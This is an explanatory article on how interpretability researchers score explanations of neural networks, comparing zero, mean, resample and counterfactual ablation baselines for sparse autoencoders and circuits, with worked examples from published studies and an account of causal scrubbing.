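# Ablation baselines, trivial models and compute-equivalent loss in scoring explanations of neural networks

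## How a recovered-performance score is calculated

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. An explanation might be that a few dozen components carry out some task, or that a list of features captures what one layer represents. To test such a claim, researchers run the network with only the explained part intact, or with that part replaced by something simpler, and measure how much of its performance remains. They usually report the result as a percentage, where 100% means the altered network does as well as the original.

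Researchers define 0% differently. Some use the network's performance with a component set to zero, some replace the component's value with an average, and some use the performance of a crude model, such as a table of which word tends to follow which. This choice can change the score for the same result from 91% to 67%. Instead of a percentage, a few researchers estimate how much training compute would produce a model that performs equally badly.

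### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

Most of these experiments use language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron picks out one situation, the model is right in that situation and guesses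 among three tokens in the others, so its loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8 nats. If the neuron divides the situations into two pairs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

At an average loss of L, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is e^−L. This is about 14% at a loss of 2 and about 5% at a loss of 3. Giving equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens results in a loss of 10.8.

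### The residual stream, sparse autoencoders and splicing

The language models in question are transformers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer turns each token into a vector (the embedding), passes it through a series of blocks, and turns the final vector into logits (the unembedding). Each block has an attention layer, whose heads move information from one token position to another, followed by an MLP layer, whose neurons work on each position separately. Every layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back in. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A transformer with no layers can at best learn which token tends to follow which, so it is a bigram model.

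An activation is any of the intermediate vectors in this process, and ablation means replacing one during a forward pass (a single run of the model from input to output) to remove what it contributes. Because the layers' outputs are added together, the effect of an ablation depends greatly on where it is done. Setting one MLP layer's output to zero removes one term from the sum, and the other terms still reach the output. Setting the whole residual stream to zero halfway through the model removes the embedding and the output of every earlier layer, so the later layers have no information about the text.

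Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues mention one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild an activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary, in the hope that the entries make more sense than the neurons. In the standard form that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, an encoder turns the activation x into a long list of feature activations f(x), and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

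f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of f(x), and the penalty keeps most of those entries at zero. The copy x̂ never matches x exactly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model, left between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

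To measure how much the missing part matters, researchers splice the SAE into the model. They run the model on ordinary text up to the point where the SAE belongs, replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and run the remaining layers. Those layers no longer receive from that site whatever the SAE failed to capture, so the loss normally goes up. Researchers test other sparse replacements the same way. For example, a transcoder imitates an MLP layer's computation, so they run it in place of the layer.

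### The general score

The experiment yields three losses: that of the original model, that of the model with the replacement, and a baseline loss that the researchers have decided to count as 0%. The score is

1 − (L_replaced − L_original) / (L_baseline − L_original).

The score is 1 minus a fraction whose numerator is the drop in performance caused by the replacement and whose denominator is the drop caused by the baseline. The score is 1 when the replaced model matches the original and 0 when it only matches the baseline. It rises above 1 if the replacement improves on the original, and falls below 0 if the replacement does worse than the baseline.

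For SAEs, the score is usually called "loss recovered", and the baseline is usually the same model with the activation at the SAE's site set to zero, as in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' definition. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, defines the score as (H* − H₀)/(H_orig − H₀), where H* is the replaced loss, H₀ is the zero-ablation loss and H_orig is the original model's loss. This formula looks different but is algebraically equivalent.

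Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, splicing in an SAE raises it to 3, and zero ablation raises it to 13. The SAE adds 1 nat of loss and zero ablation adds 11, so the score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. With the same model and SAE but a baseline that has a loss of 5, the score drops to 1 − 1/3, or 67%.

If the replacement does some damage and the other two losses are fixed, the score rises as the baseline gets worse. The score is 1 − d/(L_baseline − L_original), where d = L_replaced − L_original is the damage. Its derivative with respect to L_baseline is d/(L_baseline − L_original)², which is positive whenever d is. For any finite amount of damage, a bad enough baseline brings the score close to 100%. A baseline loss of 13 is already worse than guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, which is possible because a badly disrupted model can be confidently wrong.

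The effect is harmless in the common case where two SAEs sit at the same site in the same model. They share the original loss and the baseline loss, so the one with the lower replaced loss scores higher whatever the baseline is. Across models, or across sites within one model, the ranking can reverse. An SAE that raises the loss by 1 nat scores 91% if the gap between the baseline and original losses is 11 nats, while an SAE that raises it by half a nat scores only 83% if the gap is 3. A reader with only the percentages would pick the more damaging SAE. Converting a percentage back to nats requires the gap, since the damage is (1 − score) × (L_baseline − L_original).

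*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer transformer. The SAE that the paper examined most closely had 4,096 features and recovered 79% of the loss, meaning that replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's output raised the loss by 21% as much as zeroing them did. A dictionary 32 times larger recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", mainly because they expected a long tail of features, with each further step towards 100% needing more features than the last.

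### Ablation as the test and ablation as the baseline

With SAEs, ablation appears only in the denominator. With circuits it has another job.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components or connections that researchers claim carries out a task. The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The circuit the paper proposes has 26 attention heads, each at particular token positions, and makes up 1.1% of the model's head-position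 pairs.

To test these heads without the others, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. They left the MLP layers intact. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original performance.

Here the ablation sets the conditions under which the circuit is tested, so a more damaging ablation makes the test harder and lowers the score. When an ablation is used as the baseline instead, more damage raises the score. The table varies the two ablations separately, with the original loss fixed at 2.

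| Loss with everything outside the circuit ablated | Score with a baseline loss of 5 | Score with a baseline loss of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 91% |
| 4 | 33% | 82% |

Many circuit studies use the same kind of ablation for both the test and the baseline, so a harsher ablation can raise both losses, which move the score in opposite directions. Suppose the full model's loss is 2 nats, a mild ablation gives a test loss of 3 and a baseline loss of 5, and a harsh one gives 4 and 13. Switching from mild to harsh doubles the damage to the circuit's performance, from 1 nat to 2, yet the score rises from 67% to 82%. With other numbers, the score could have fallen. Knowing that a study used a harsher ablation is therefore not enough to tell whether its scores are strict or generous.

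Which ablation method is harsher can vary between experiments. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit and got lower scores when they replaced activations with values from another input (resample ablation) than when they used averages (mean ablation). *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the opposite from early experiments on its own models. Good scores were much easier to get with activation patching, which Miller and colleagues treat as the same thing as resample ablation, than with mean ablation, and the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

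### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, with everything outside it ablated, matches the full model on the task. Marks and colleagues calculate it as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is any measure of performance, M is the full model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every node ablated. This is the general score again, for a measure where higher is better. Their ablation replaces activations with averages over examples of the task, so 0% stands for a model with information about the task in general and none about the particular sentence. The 87% for the indirect-object circuit has a different zero. It is simply 3.10 divided by 3.56, and 0% would mean even odds between the two names. If the fully ablated model still favoured the right name by 1 logit, Marks and colleagues' formula would give the same circuit 82%.

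Completeness, in the broad sense, is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one does. Either circuit alone reproduces the model's performance, so a researcher who finds one gets a perfect faithfulness score and has no reason to look for the other.

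In GPT-2 small, the attention heads that copy the right name to the output seemed essential, but knocking them all out at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do the copying made up for the loss.

Their paper accordingly gives completeness a narrower meaning: circuit and model should still agree when researchers remove parts of the circuit from both. For every subset K of the circuit C, the gap

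|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference and the backslash means "without". In the example with two identical circuits, let K be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. Taking K away from the circuit leaves nothing, and taking it away from the model leaves the undiscovered twin, which still does the task. The gap is large, and the omission comes to light.

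A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, even ignoring token positions, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads. Its performance differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the simpler circuit, but it was the worse explanation, because even random subsets showed that it was incomplete.

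Later work mostly uses a cheaper test, which is to ablate the circuit itself and see what the rest of the model can still do. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adopts it on the ground that sampling too few subsets may give unreliable results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow Marks and colleagues and put the rest of the model through the same formula as the circuit:

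(m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on "completeness", so lower completeness is better. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons that came close to both scores on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B (choosing "are" after "The parents").

The numerator is Wang and colleagues' gap, ignoring its sign, for the single case where K is the whole circuit. Checking only this case can miss gaps that appear when K is smaller. Suppose a backup component outside the circuit depends on a signal from an early component inside it. Ablating the whole circuit also disables the backup, so performance collapses and the circuit looks complete. Ablating only the later part of the circuit would have left the backup running and revealed the gap.

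Ablating only the circuit takes less compute and still reveals much that faithfulness misses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scores circuits by the probability of the correct token, and 14 of its 16 20-neuron circuits reached at least 95% of the full model's probability. Only 11 of the 16 were complete enough that ablating them cut the probability to a fifth or less. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but the model could still make it with that circuit ablated, which suggests redundant pathways.

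When researchers ablate the circuit instead of its surroundings, a more damaging ablation pushes the score towards 0, which counts in the circuit's favour. Karvonen and colleagues use "completeness" in yet another way, for whether a small set of SAE features captures a whole concept.

### Other quantities that researchers score

Besides loss and logit difference, the options include accuracy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top choice is correct. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, and it can be computed without a correct answer to compare against. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses both metrics. It measures faithfulness by KL divergence and uses accuracy to check whether the circuit is sufficient for the task. It also measures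 accuracy with only the rest of the model running, to check whether the circuit is necessary.

The measures can disagree sharply about the same circuit. If a model choosing between two tokens gives the right one 60% and a circuit gives it 90%, their accuracy is the same, so the circuit matches perfectly by that measure. The logit difference rises from 0.41 to 2.20, so the circuit "recovers" about 540% of it. The cross-entropy loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, better than the original. The KL divergence is 0.31 nats, which correctly reflects that the circuit behaves differently from the model. This kind of overshooting occurs in *Sparse Transformer* when the neurons outside the circuit collectively suppress the right answer, so ablating them helps.

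Whether overshooting is a fault depends on the purpose of the circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and it splits faithfulness into two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and it rewards finding the components that help with the task. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and 1, and it rewards matching the full model, including the components that reduce performance. A circuit that recovers 540% of the logit difference does very well on the performance ratio and very badly on the distance.

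## The case for zero ablation as the baseline

Zero ablation came into SAE research as a way to measure what one layer contributes. Bricken and colleagues wanted to know how much of the benefit of their model's single MLP layer remained when an SAE's output replaced the layer's activations. Setting those activations to zero gave them the loss of the model without the layer. Zero also had a clear meaning there, because the activations were the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are off at zero.

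Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied the measure to larger models in April 2024. Their paper introduced the gated SAE, which computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and compared it with the standard design. They scored both designs against zero ablation on the MLP layers, attention layers and residual stream of two open language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used the same baseline in SAEBench, where they evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

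A practical advantage of zero ablation is that every team replaces an activation with the same vector. With mean ablation, two teams that average over different texts will replace the same activation with different values. The loss after zero ablation still depends on the text used to measure it, but so do the other two losses in the formula.

Keeping zero ablation as the baseline also lets researchers set new results beside earlier ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained some of their SAEs on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, which they considered the closest comparison to Bricken and colleagues' experiment. This advantage is limited, because percentages calculated with the same formula are not comparable when the models or sites differ.

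### Why the baseline cannot reorder SAEs at one site

The main defence of zero ablation is that the choice of baseline makes no difference to the comparison researchers most often want, between two SAEs at the same site of the same model. Write g for the gap L_baseline − L_original. For one site in one model, tested on one body of text, L_baseline and g are constants, so the score is a linear function of L_replaced, with slope −1/g. For two SAEs, A and B, the difference is

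score_A − score_B = (L_B − L_A)/g.

As long as g is positive, the SAE with the lower loss gets the higher score. Switching to another baseline with a gap of g′ gives

1 − new score = (g/g′) × (1 − old score).

Changing the baseline multiplies every SAE's shortfall from 100% by the same factor, so the SAEs' ranking stays the same. A graph of score against sparsity also keeps its shape, and only the numbers on the vertical axis change. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues use this argument in the conference version of their paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, to show that a different baseline would not have affected their conclusions.

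The condition that g is positive matters at one site in their data, the attention layer in the last block of Gemma-7B. Two of the standard SAEs there had almost no active features, so they output nearly the same vector for every token. Splicing them in lowered the loss from 2.54 to 2.43. The researchers found that replacing the activation with its mean also lowered the loss at this site, and they noted that their text differed from Gemma's original training data. With the mean as the baseline, g would have been negative and the formula would have given the worse of two SAEs the higher score. Zero ablation raises the loss to 3.08, so g is positive and the better SAE scores higher, although the two nearly inactive SAEs score 121% and 122%.

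### Zero-ablation losses by site

The argument fails when g varies, as it does between sites, layers and models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the losses after zero ablation for every site they studied. The original loss is 2.5426 for Gemma-7B and 1.9699 for Pythia-2.8B.

| Model and layer | MLP set to zero | Attention set to zero | Residual stream set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 6 | 2.7764 | 2.7295 | 16.1549 |
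| Gemma-7B, layer 13 | 2.5878 | 2.5566 | 30.3588 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20 | 2.6881 | 2.5726 | 19.5891 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 27 | 26.1114 | 3.0819 | 12.4534 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 4 | 2.0460 | 2.0361 | 13.0434 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 12 | 2.0167 | 2.0131 | 10.6558 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16 | 2.0098 | 2.0046 | 11.6820 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 20 | 2.1022 | 2.0269 | 10.4578 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 28 | 2.0145 | 1.9760 | 27.8663 |

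Zeroing most MLP and attention sites raises the model's loss by less than 0.25 nats, while zeroing the residual stream raises it by 8 to 28 nats. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, the increase is 27.8 nats for the residual stream and 0.014 for attention, so one percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to about 2,000 times as many nats in the residual stream as in attention.

Two gated SAEs at layer 6 of Gemma-7B raise the loss by almost the same amount. The one in the residual stream raises it by 0.0247 nats and the one at the MLP output by 0.0254. Their scores are

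residual stream: 1 − 0.0247/13.6123 = 99.8%

MLP output: 1 − 0.0254/0.2338 = 89.1%.

A standard SAE at the MLP output of layer 13 does slightly less damage than either, 0.0238 nats, and scores 47%.

The residual-stream SAE in this comparison has about 800 active features per token and the layer-6 MLP SAE has about 45, but matching them for sparsity makes the result stranger. Another residual-stream SAE at the same layer, with about 46 active features, raises the loss by 0.0309 nats, which is more than the MLP SAE does, and still scores 99.8%. Comparing only SAEs at the same kind of site does not solve the problem either. At the MLP output of layer 27, where zeroing raises the loss to 26, a gated SAE that raises the loss by 0.22 nats scores 99.1%.

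Averages over sites inherit the problem. If dᵢ is the damage at site i and gᵢ is the gap there, the average score over n sites is

1 − (1/n) × Σ dᵢ/gᵢ,

so the damage at each site counts in inverse proportion to the gap. The published figures contain a case where this changes the winner. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, take one standard and one gated SAE from the residual stream and one of each from attention, all with between 28 and 37 active features per token.

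| SAE design | Rise in loss, residual stream | Rise in loss, attention | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3579 | 0.0048 | 82.1% |
| Gated | 0.1057 | 0.0051 | 81.7% |

The gated SAEs do less than a third as much total damage as the standard ones, but the standard ones have the higher average score. The standard SAEs' advantage of 0.0003 nats at the attention site outweighs their disadvantage of a quarter of a nat in the residual stream. A baseline that did less damage to the residual stream would have reversed the result. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison of designs by testing SAEs at a single residual-stream site in each of two models.

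Dividing by the gap is still useful because it shows an SAE's error relative to what the layer contributes. At layer 13, the SAE raises the loss by 0.0238 nats, which looks negligible, but zeroing the whole MLP raises it by only 0.0452 nats. The SAE has lost more than half of the layer's contribution, so it scores 47%. Someone who wants to know how well an SAE captures a particular layer may therefore prefer the percentage to the raw figure, provided that zeroing the layer accurately measures its contribution.

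### Objections to zero

Most activations have no natural zero. A ReLU neuron does, but the output of a whole layer is a vector that may have a large constant part, which later layers come to depend on during training. Setting the output to zero removes this constant along with everything that varies between texts.

In Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers of a block take the same input and add their outputs to the residual stream together. Subtracting a fixed vector from the MLP's output and adding it to the attention layer's output would not change any of the model's predictions, but it would change the loss after zeroing the MLP's output, and with it the score of any SAE at that site. The baseline therefore depends partly on how the model happens to divide a constant between the two layers.

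Removing the constant also makes it easy to score above 0%. An SAE with no active features still outputs its decoder bias b_dec, which is the same for every token and carries no information about the text. One standard SAE at the MLP output of layer 6 in Gemma-7B averaged 0.2 active features per token, so it output only the bias on at least about 80% of tokens, yet it scored 42%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that if the baseline were the mean activation, scores would tend towards zero as SAEs became sparser.

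Zeroing the residual stream destroys the model's predictions. At layer 27, the last layer of Gemma-7B, it makes every logit equal, so the model gives the same probability to each of the 256,128 entries in its vocabulary. The loss is then ln 256,128, or 12.4534, which is the figure in the table. The loss is higher at the three earlier layers because the remaining layers turn the zeroed input into confident wrong predictions.

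With a baseline this poor, an SAE can score highly even if it raises the loss a lot. One gated SAE in the residual stream at layer 13 scores 98.3% while raising the loss by 0.47 nats, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 38%. At layer 6, a score of 90% would correspond to a rise of 1.36 nats, which would cut that probability by about three quarters.

### The authors' replies and the move to raw losses

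When Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their paper on the AI Alignment Forum, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, asked why zero should be the relevant baseline. In Gao's experiments, zero ablation had made the loss drastically worse, so it was unclear whether recovering 90% meant much. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, despite having a tiny fraction of its abilities, and proposed measuring the equivalent reduction in training compute instead. Gao is the first author of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which scores an autoencoder trained on GPT-4 in both ways.

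Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the paper, both replied, and neither defended zero ablation as a good baseline. Nanda called it "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially in the residual stream. He thought the choice didn't matter for this paper, because it compared gated and standard SAEs and a different baseline would only rescale the scores. Conmy said the team had used zero mainly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic, the company that produced Bricken and colleagues' paper. He added that zero was a little easier to explain, since using a mean requires saying which data it comes from.

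Conmy also announced that an updated version of the paper would give all the cross-entropy losses so that readers could rescale them. The update's tables list the original, spliced and zero-ablated loss for each SAE. This is a better answer to Gao than the ranking argument, because it also helps readers who want to compare sites. They can calculate how many nats of loss an SAE adds, or substitute any other baseline whose loss they know.

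Conmy had reservations about Gao's alternative, mainly because of the resources it requires. He also objected at first that it would not transfer well between sites. Gao replied that any measure based on reconstruction has that problem, because some parts of a model hold more important information than others. Conmy then withdrew the objection, noting that one could rescale a compute-based figure for each site, just as loss recovered rescales the loss.

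Rajamanoharan and colleagues included their doubts in the conference version of the paper, where they write that zero ablation is arguably too poor a baseline and that mean ablation is better justified. They also suggest that the raw rise in loss (delta LM loss) may be more informative than any normalised score, since it lets readers directly compare different parts of the same model. They kept the zero-ablation scores in that paper's graphs but used delta LM loss in their next study of SAE designs.

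Not every new release still uses zero ablation as its baseline. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of SAEs for the Qwen3 models and measures their fidelity by delta LM loss and the fraction of variance explained, neither of which uses zero ablation. The fraction of variance explained compares the SAE's reconstruction error with the error of always predicting the mean activation, so a score of 0% corresponds to predicting the mean rather than zero.

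He and colleagues report the raw rise in loss (delta LM loss), which lets them compare sites directly. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs in the residual stream and at MLP outputs generally preserved the model's performance better than SAEs at attention outputs. This result would have been hard to interpret with zero-ablation scores, because zero-ablating the residual stream raises the loss enormously. He and colleagues also average delta LM loss over all layers for each kind of site, so a one-nat rise counts equally in every layer. However, a small rise may still mean only that the layer contributes little.

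## The case for mean and resample ablation

Zeroing an activation also removes its constant part. Wang and colleagues suspected that this made their results noisy when they zeroed attention heads, so they tested their indirect-object circuit with mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a stated set of inputs. The main alternative, resample ablation, uses the activation's value on another input, usually a random one from the same set.

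Both methods remove the information that varies across the set and keep the information that is constant. For example, a head might output a person's name on every sentence in the set. Part of its activation is common to all the sentences and indicates that a name is coming, and the rest depends on which name it is. Zeroing the activation removes both parts. Mean and resample ablation keep the common part, but mean ablation replaces the rest with an average over different names, and resample ablation replaces it with the corresponding part from another sentence.

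Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The model uses one of its connections only to get the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling this connection has no effect, so a circuit can leave it out, but zeroing it destroys the positions, so the circuit must include it. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms based on resampling, using the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, and none of the algorithms fully recovered it. When the resample-ablation circuit was used instead, all three recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide whether working out the positions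 is part of the task.

### Choosing the reference inputs

With either method, researchers must choose which inputs the replacement values come from. In a LessWrong summary of their work, Miller and colleagues recommended zero ablation for finding the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation for leaving that mechanism out. A reader objected that averaging over general web text should work just as well as zeroing, so "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the researcher names a dataset, and Miller and colleagues agreed. Most web text doesn't call for a name at any given point, so an average over it contains little information that a name should come next.

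Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names because one name always appears twice in the task's own sentences. An average over those sentences would still contain the information that a name had been repeated, which helps to solve the task.

Researchers must also choose whether to average at each token position separately. Wang and colleagues did, and they also averaged separately for each of their 15 sentence templates, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a 2026 study of arithmetic in language models, also averages at each position, using a large set of sums separate from the test questions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which searches for backup attention heads, averages over all positions in 96 prompts. Averaging across positions removes more, because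 it also discards whatever depends only on position.

Changing the reference set can reverse a result. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) first used means over prompts with many different pairs of labels, then used means over only those prompts with the same labels as the prompt being tested. One of its findings reversed. A circuit-only result for the model Qwen also fell from +0.49 to −0.28, while the corresponding results for two other models rose.

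Counterfactual ablation matches the reference input to the prompt as closely as possible. Each prompt gets a partner that differs only in the information relevant to the task, and the replacement activation comes from that partner. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write A(x) for the activation on prompt x, which gives these replacements:

mean ablation: E[A(X′)]

resample ablation: A(X′)

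counterfactual ablation: A(π(x))

Here X′ is a random input from the reference set, E is the average over that set, and π(x) is the partner of x. Researchers can also average over all the partners. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this to check results it first obtained with zero ablation.

The partner shares nearly all its tokens with the original prompt, so its activations rarely conflict with those in the rest of the model. However, Li and Janson point out that researchers must design the pairs by hand for each task, and some tasks have no suitable pairs. The replacement also depends on the prompt, so it can reveal useful information about the prompt.

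### Why the methods give different numbers

The simplest case is a network whose output is a single activation A, with mean m and variance v. Let the loss be the squared distance between the altered output and the original one, so the original loss is zero. Replacing A with a constant c costs, on average,

E[(A − c)²] = v + (m − c)².

Zero ablation sets c to 0 and gives an expected squared error of v + m². Mean ablation sets c to m and gives v, the lowest expected error of any constant. Resample ablation replaces A with an independent draw A′ from the same distribution. The formula applies with c = A′, and (m − A′)² is v on average, so the expected error is 2v.

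Suppose that m is 3 and v is 1, and that running an explanation in place of the activation gives an average squared error of 0.5.

| Baseline | Cost | Cost here | Score of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | v + m² | 10 | 95% |
| Mean ablation | v | 1 | 50% |
| Resample ablation | 2v | 2 | 75% |

A trivial explanation that always output the average, 3, would have an error of 1, so it would score 90% against zero ablation, 0% against mean ablation and 50% against resample ablation. Of the three baselines, only mean ablation gives no credit for outputting the average. Resample ablation gives half credit because a random value is a worse guess than the average.

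Resampling is mean ablation with a sample of one. Averaging over n random inputs gives an expected squared error of v + v/n, where v is the error from using the exact mean. The error is therefore 2v for a single input and approaches v as the sample grows. Wang and colleagues used about seven examples per template, which by this formula would give 14% more error than the exact mean. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit's score rose steadily with the number of examples, as the formula predicts when the ablation is used as the test.

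When a study uses the same ablation for both the test and the baseline, mean and resample ablation can give the same score. Suppose the output is the sum of two independent activations with variances v₁ and v₂, and the circuit contains only the first. With mean ablation, the mean squared error is v₂ for the test and v₁ + v₂ for the baseline. Resampling doubles both errors, so the score is v₁/(v₁ + v₂) with either method.

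### What changes the order in real networks

Mean ablation gives a loss no higher than resampling does on average whenever the loss is a convex function of the ablated activation, because the loss at the average of several values is then never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy loss is convex in the logits, so this holds for a component that affects the logits only by adding to them.

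The outputs of most components pass through further nonlinear layers, and resampling can then raise the loss less than mean ablation does. Suppose an activation is either −1 or 1, equally often, and later layers use only its size. Resampling never changes the size, so it doesn't affect the loss. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, a size the later layers have never received. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant if the loss is squared error and the rest of the model is linear in the activation, but that it can be arbitrarily bad in a highly nonlinear model.

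Cross-entropy can also make the gap between the methods much larger than a factor of two, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model uses one component to distinguish two equally common inputs and gives the right answer a probability of 99%. If removing the component's information left the model at 50%, the loss would be 0.69 nats. Resampling supplies the wrong input's activation half the time, and the model then gives the right answer only 1%, so the average loss is 2.31 nats. In Li and Janson's version the model is certain, so a wrong activation makes the loss infinite.

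*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* contains a real case of this kind. When everything outside the circuit was ablated and the labels were ordinary words, resampling reduced the model's margin for the right label by 0.5 to 0.9 nats more than mean ablation did. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, resampling reduced the margin no more than mean ablation did. The paper attributes this difference to many heads outside the circuit that carry evidence about word labels but not about symbols. Half the resampled prompts have the other label as their answer, so resampling from them makes those heads supply evidence for the wrong word.

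When several components are resampled at once, the result can depend on whether their replacement values come from the same input. If two activations always cancel each other out, replacing both with their means leaves the output unchanged, as does resampling both from the same input. Resampling them from different inputs breaks the cancellation and adds 2v to the expected squared error, where v is the variance of each activation.

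### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary resample ablation tests the claim that a component doesn't matter. Many explanations also include claims about what the important components compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends resampling to test these claims.

A researcher writes the network as a graph of computations and the explanation as a smaller graph of understandable steps, then states which part of the network carries out each step. This hypothesis treats any part without a matching step as irrelevant, so it implies which inputs are interchangeable at each point. For example, suppose a model takes three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first is greater than 3 and component B checks whether the second is. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are then interchangeable at A, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, but not at B, because 6 is greater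 than 3 and 0 is not.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. Pick a random input as the reference, and start at the model's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the current point, check what the hypothesis says it computes.
3. If the hypothesis assigns it a feature, pick a random input that agrees with the reference on that feature. Treat this input as the new reference for that component, and repeat the procedure for everything that feeds into it.
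4. If the hypothesis says the component is irrelevant, use its activation on an unrelated random input. Irrelevant components that feed into the same point share one random input.
5. Run the model on the resulting mixture of activations, record the loss, and average over many references.

If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same. A hypothesis that allows no swaps would score 100% without explaining anything, so researchers have to consider how specific a hypothesis is as well as its score. The method can also take a lot of compute, because different paths through the model can need different inputs and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

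### The induction-head experiment

Redwood's researchers tried the method on induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then after a second "urs" the model can predict "ley" by finding what followed the first. Their model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers, and they identified two induction heads in the second layer.

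An attention head matches a query at the current position against a key at each earlier position to determine where it attends, and the value at a position determines what the head copies from there. In the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token that came before it. At the second "urs", an induction head attends to the position marked "urs", which holds "ley", and copies that token. The researchers first hypothesized that the induction head's keys depend only on that first-layer head, and its queries and values only on the tokens.

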